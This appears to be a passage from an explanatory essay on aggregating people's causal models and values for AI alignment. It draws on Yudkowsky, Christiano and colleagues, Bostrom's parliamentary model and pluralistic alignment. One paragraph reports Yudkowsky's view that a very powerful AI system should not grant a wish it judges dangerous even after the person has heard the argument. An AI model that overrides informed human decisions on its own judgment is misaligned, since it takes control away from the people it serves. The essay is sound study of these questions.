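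There is also more than one way to relax the conditions. Bradley and colleagues conclude that the right way depends on the decision at hand, how the experts disagree, how much the group trusts them and whether somebody might manipulate the agenda. A government could reasonably combine the same people's beliefs by one rule for famine relief and another for trade policy. People's beliefs alone therefore don't determine a single combined model.

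That is a milder kind of indefiniteness. "The opinion of the committee" also has no fixed meaning until the committee adopts a procedure, yet committees still reach opinions. But whoever chooses the procedure has some influence over the result. Yudkowsky accepts that this is true of his own proposal, and says that a programmer who hands the decisions to humanity has still made a decision.

### What a designer could use instead

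A designer who wants something to call "the human model" has several candidates. The table compares them on five questions.

| Candidate | Does it always exist? | Does it keep what everyone accepts? | Does it contain what people value? | Can it predict interventions? | Does it favour nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's model | Yes | Yes | Only what that person values | Yes | No |
| A pooled model | Not under every rule | Not always | If the agreed list of variables does | If its arrows are causal and form no loop | Perhaps, but somebody picks the rule |
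| The causal claims that everyone accepts | Yes, but there may be few | Yes | Only what everyone can describe | Only where everyone expects the same effect | Yes |
| A common abstraction | Yes, but it may have a single state | Only what it can express | Often not | Only the few it can express | Yes |
| The model people would reach with more information | Unclear, and there may be several | Not if everyone is wrong | Perhaps not | Probably, if people could experiment | It depends on how they get there |
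| Everyone's models, kept separate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Each can, but the answers may differ | Until somebody sets the weights |

The causal claims that everyone accepts would have to stay a list, because in a graph each missing arrow would count as a denial.

Keeping what everyone accepts can also be a disadvantage. If everyone in a city believes that bad air causes cholera, advice based on a model that keeps this belief will be bad. The model that people would reach with more information is attractive because it can drop shared mistakes. It is also the closest of the six to Yudkowsky's proposal.

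But there may be no single model that people would reach. Yudkowsky says that different possible futures of Fred would probably design different AI systems, and he calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". Christiano and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement for you to watch. Five years later you decide to devote your time to making paperclips, and nobody looking back over those years would notice anything wrong with how you reached that decision.

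They suggest comparing this future self with the ones who saw other advertisements. Nearly all of the others think a world full of paperclips would be bad, so the designer should distrust the exception. They also explain why the typical future self isn't always the right guide. Suppose that most mixtures of gases slowly drive people mad without obvious symptoms. If a designer averages over many possible atmospheres, the typical future self will be mad, and the exception will be the one who kept breathing ordinary air.

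The designer therefore needs to know which experiences improve people's judgement and which damage it. This is also a question about causes, and people disagree about it. Some parents think a religious education helps a child see what matters, while others think it makes this harder. If the designer needs a causal model of learning to define the model that people would reach, they must deal with the original disagreement about causes first.

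A better-informed model might also lack variables for the things that people value. Christiano and colleagues consider searching for the changes to the human network that would most improve its predictions. In the worst case, the network that predicts best has no variables for diamonds or robbers, and people who adopted it could no longer say whether the diamond was safe.

Keeping everyone's models separate does best in the table only because it postpones choosing between them. The result is a collection of human models, so the phrase "the human world model" still has nothing to refer to.

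### Taking the variables and leaving the beliefs

Perhaps the system doesn't need anyone's causal beliefs. To help Fred, it needs to know what a diamond is and that he wants one. It can ignore his guess about the boxes. Famine experts 1 and 2 both want people to have enough to eat. The system can take the variable "famine" from them and use its own model to decide whether a guaranteed harvest would prevent one. Nobody then has to combine the experts' conflicting graphs.

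This reply handles many disagreements, but it works less well when a variable's meaning depends on its causes and effects. De Blanc requires a translation to depend only on the structure of the two models, not their labels. On his approach, a person who changes their mind about what causes famine also changes the structure that determines what "famine" translates to.

Christiano and colleagues discuss an AI system that knows that viruses cause flu, while the people who question it think that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party. If a virus was responsible, the system should say that miasma was present, because the virus is what normally produces the outbreaks that people explain by miasma. If a poisoner had worked through the guest list, it should say that there was no miasma, even though people would have thought there was. The translation follows the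 role that miasma plays in people's explanations. (The researchers wouldn't hold a wrong answer here against a training method, because the concept is too vague for unambiguous statements.)

Suppose two people believe in miasma and want less of it. Edith thinks it rises from swamps and causes fevers. Oskar thinks it rises from sewage and causes cholera. The system's model contains malaria parasites, which swamp mosquitoes carry, and cholera bacteria, which live in fouled water. If the system translates each wish separately, Edith's becomes a wish for fewer parasites and Oskar's becomes a wish for fewer bacteria, and the system can act on both.

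If somebody merges the two models first by keeping every arrow, the merged model has arrows from swamps and sewage to miasma, and from miasma to fevers and cholera. Nothing in the system's model comes from both sources and causes both diseases. The closest match might be "parasites or bacteria", but with that translation the merged model falsely predicts that draining the swamps would reduce cholera. So the order of merging and translating can matter, and in this case it's better to translate first.

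A defender of the reply can say that Edith and Oskar care about illness rather than miasma itself, and would lose interest in bad air once they learned about parasites and bacteria. That seems right, and it shows that many values that depend on a causal theory are only means to something else. A value can also survive the theory that came with it. Yudkowsky's Fred hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish not to hate would grow stronger over the years, even after he learned that such beings are a myth.

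In harder cases, the causal history is part of what people want. Someone who returns to a chair after a minute expects it to look the same because nothing has happened to it. Christiano and colleagues say that if a thief had replaced it with a perfect copy, it would be wrong to report that the chair had simply stood there. Causal history also matters to people in more important cases, such as voting. Ann and Bob might both want voters to choose freely, but Ann thinks that political advertising bypasses people's judgement, and Bob thinks that it informs them. Even if the system knows exactly what each advertisement does to each voter, it still has to decide whether the votes were free when the true mechanism fits neither description.

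### Translating each person's values separately

The designer could also translate each person's values separately and combine the results. This doesn't require a common human model, only that the system's own model make every distinction that anyone makes. Kostka and Chudziak prove that a set of beliefs that fits one way of grouping states also fits any finer grouping, so moving to a finer model doesn't require changing anyone's beliefs.

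Christiano and colleagues sketch a procedure of this kind for one person. The system describes the person's possible situations a day from now, and the person chooses which of those future selves to trust with further decisions, perhaps preferring one who has eaten to one who missed a meal. That future self chooses the next, and so on, until a much wiser delegate evaluates what the system should do. The person may also choose somebody else as the delegate. Because the future is uncertain, each choice is between probability distributions over delegates. The researchers say this raises difficult but, they think, solvable questions about how to aggregate the delegates' views. These questions arise even when the procedure starts from a single person.

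The main advantage with many people is having one set of probabilities for everybody. Ann and Bob, who want opposite things from Z, both favoured a costly policy because they disagreed about what it would do. If the system's model gives the policy a 90% chance of making Z high, the policy is worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.1 to Bob before the cost. The total is 1, the same as without the policy, so the system should reject the policy because of its cost. The theorems about groups that differ in both beliefs and values no longer apply. If the system adds up people's expected utilities under these probabilities, it will never reject an option that they make better for everyone.

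Ann and Bob may not be grateful to the AI system, since both asked for the policy. Yudkowsky thinks that a human friend shouldn't go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, and should defer to Fred if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. He makes an exception for very powerful systems, because he doesn't think a genie helps Fred by warning him that his wish is dangerous and then granting it anyway. Either way, the single model in this procedure belongs to the AI system, and people have to accept its account of what causes what.

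The designer still has to combine the translated values. Utilities have no common unit, so multiplying all of Ann's by ten changes none of her choices but gives her ten times the weight in a sum. Bargaining avoids the need for a common unit, but the result depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. Arbital discusses Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, which lets each party use more of its limited influence on the decisions it cares about most. In Bostrom's original version, each party has a chance of becoming dictator if they don't agree. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection that this gives too much power to people who want to harm others.

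Suppose that 1% of people would, as dictator, create a hell for everyone else, and that the other 99% would create a good future. If ordinary people value the good future at 1, an empty future at 0 and the hell at −100, then choosing a dictator at random is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. They would rather give the 1% everything they ask for, short of hell, than take that risk. This problem of social choice arises even though nobody in the example has a false belief, so it remains after translating values separately has removed the causal disagreement.

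Yudkowsky has a different objection to starting from individuals. The programmers would have to settle in advance who counts as an individual and how people's wishes interact, and a system that served each person separately would have no way to correct those rules later. A system that began with humanity's collective wishes could still switch to individual ones. He also worries that a six-month-old's wishes may not include growing into an adult.

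### Whether evidence would bring the models together

Disagreements about causes are often disagreements about facts, and people can agree on how to settle a factual question before they know the answer. In a hypothetical example on Arbital, two scientists disagree about the mass of an electron. Millikan thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither wants an AI system to adopt the other's figure. A compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams, their geometric average, would be wrong by a factor of a thousand on either view. But both could accept a system that starts with a preference for simple theories and updates on the evidence.

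This is a good reason not to average people's causal models if evidence can distinguish between them. It also lets people commit early, while each still expects to win. But it doesn't guarantee a single answer. If people disagree about which of the two coins affects the other, watching more tosses would never distinguish between their models. Preferring the simpler model wouldn't help either, because each needs three probabilities.

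Kostka and Chudziak mention Aumann's 1976 theorem that two people who start with the same prior probabilities and update correctly can't go on disagreeing about an event once their current probabilities are common knowledge. The theorem doesn't apply to the people with the coins, because they start from different priors. Each was sure of a different arrow before the first toss.

An experiment would settle the matter for the coins. For conflict and famine, an experiment would mean starting a war or withholding food to see what happened. Time order and chance events such as droughts can sometimes take the place of an experiment. Where they can't, a person who knew everything a well-informed AI system knew might still not know what causes what.

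### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with different values, often using social choice theory. The worry behind it goes back at least to *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), which asks whether human values are consistent or conflict between individuals and between cultures. A method designed to handle conflicting values won't necessarily work for people who disagree about causes.

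Suppose a system asks 100 people whether an agency should pay for irrigation or for peace talks. All of them care only about preventing famine. Sixty choose irrigation because they think drought is the main danger, and forty choose peace talks because they think war is. A system that treats the answers as values will conclude that people differ in what they care about, and it might divide the money 60 to 40. But if the forty are right, most of the money goes to irrigation that won't prevent the famine, and people starve even though all 100 wanted to prevent it.

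The opposite mistake is to treat a difference in values as ignorance. Some people who wanted Mongin's bridge hoped to keep their traditional way of life. If they learned from a system that the bridge would end it, they would have a reason to oppose the bridge, but no reason to want that way of life to end.

People rank policies based on both what they want and what they expect each policy to do, so rankings can't separate disagreements about goals from disagreements about effects. To separate them, a system could have people rate outcomes and then, as a separate step, predict what each policy would do. The outcomes would need to be described in enough detail that people don't fill the gaps with their own causal beliefs.

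Recent work on combining opinions has tended to address one part of this at a time. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* deals with beliefs about causes. Kurata and Nakamura's 2025 paper covers values too, but its ranges of probabilities don't record why people hold their beliefs. Yudkowsky's older proposal separates beliefs from values by correcting people's beliefs before looking for agreement among their wishes. But it relies on a system that already knows the facts, and on people's willingness to let that system act on wishes they don't yet have. A less ambitious system could record both what people want and what they think causes it. It could then tell Ann and Bob that they support the same policy for opposite reasons, and ask them again.
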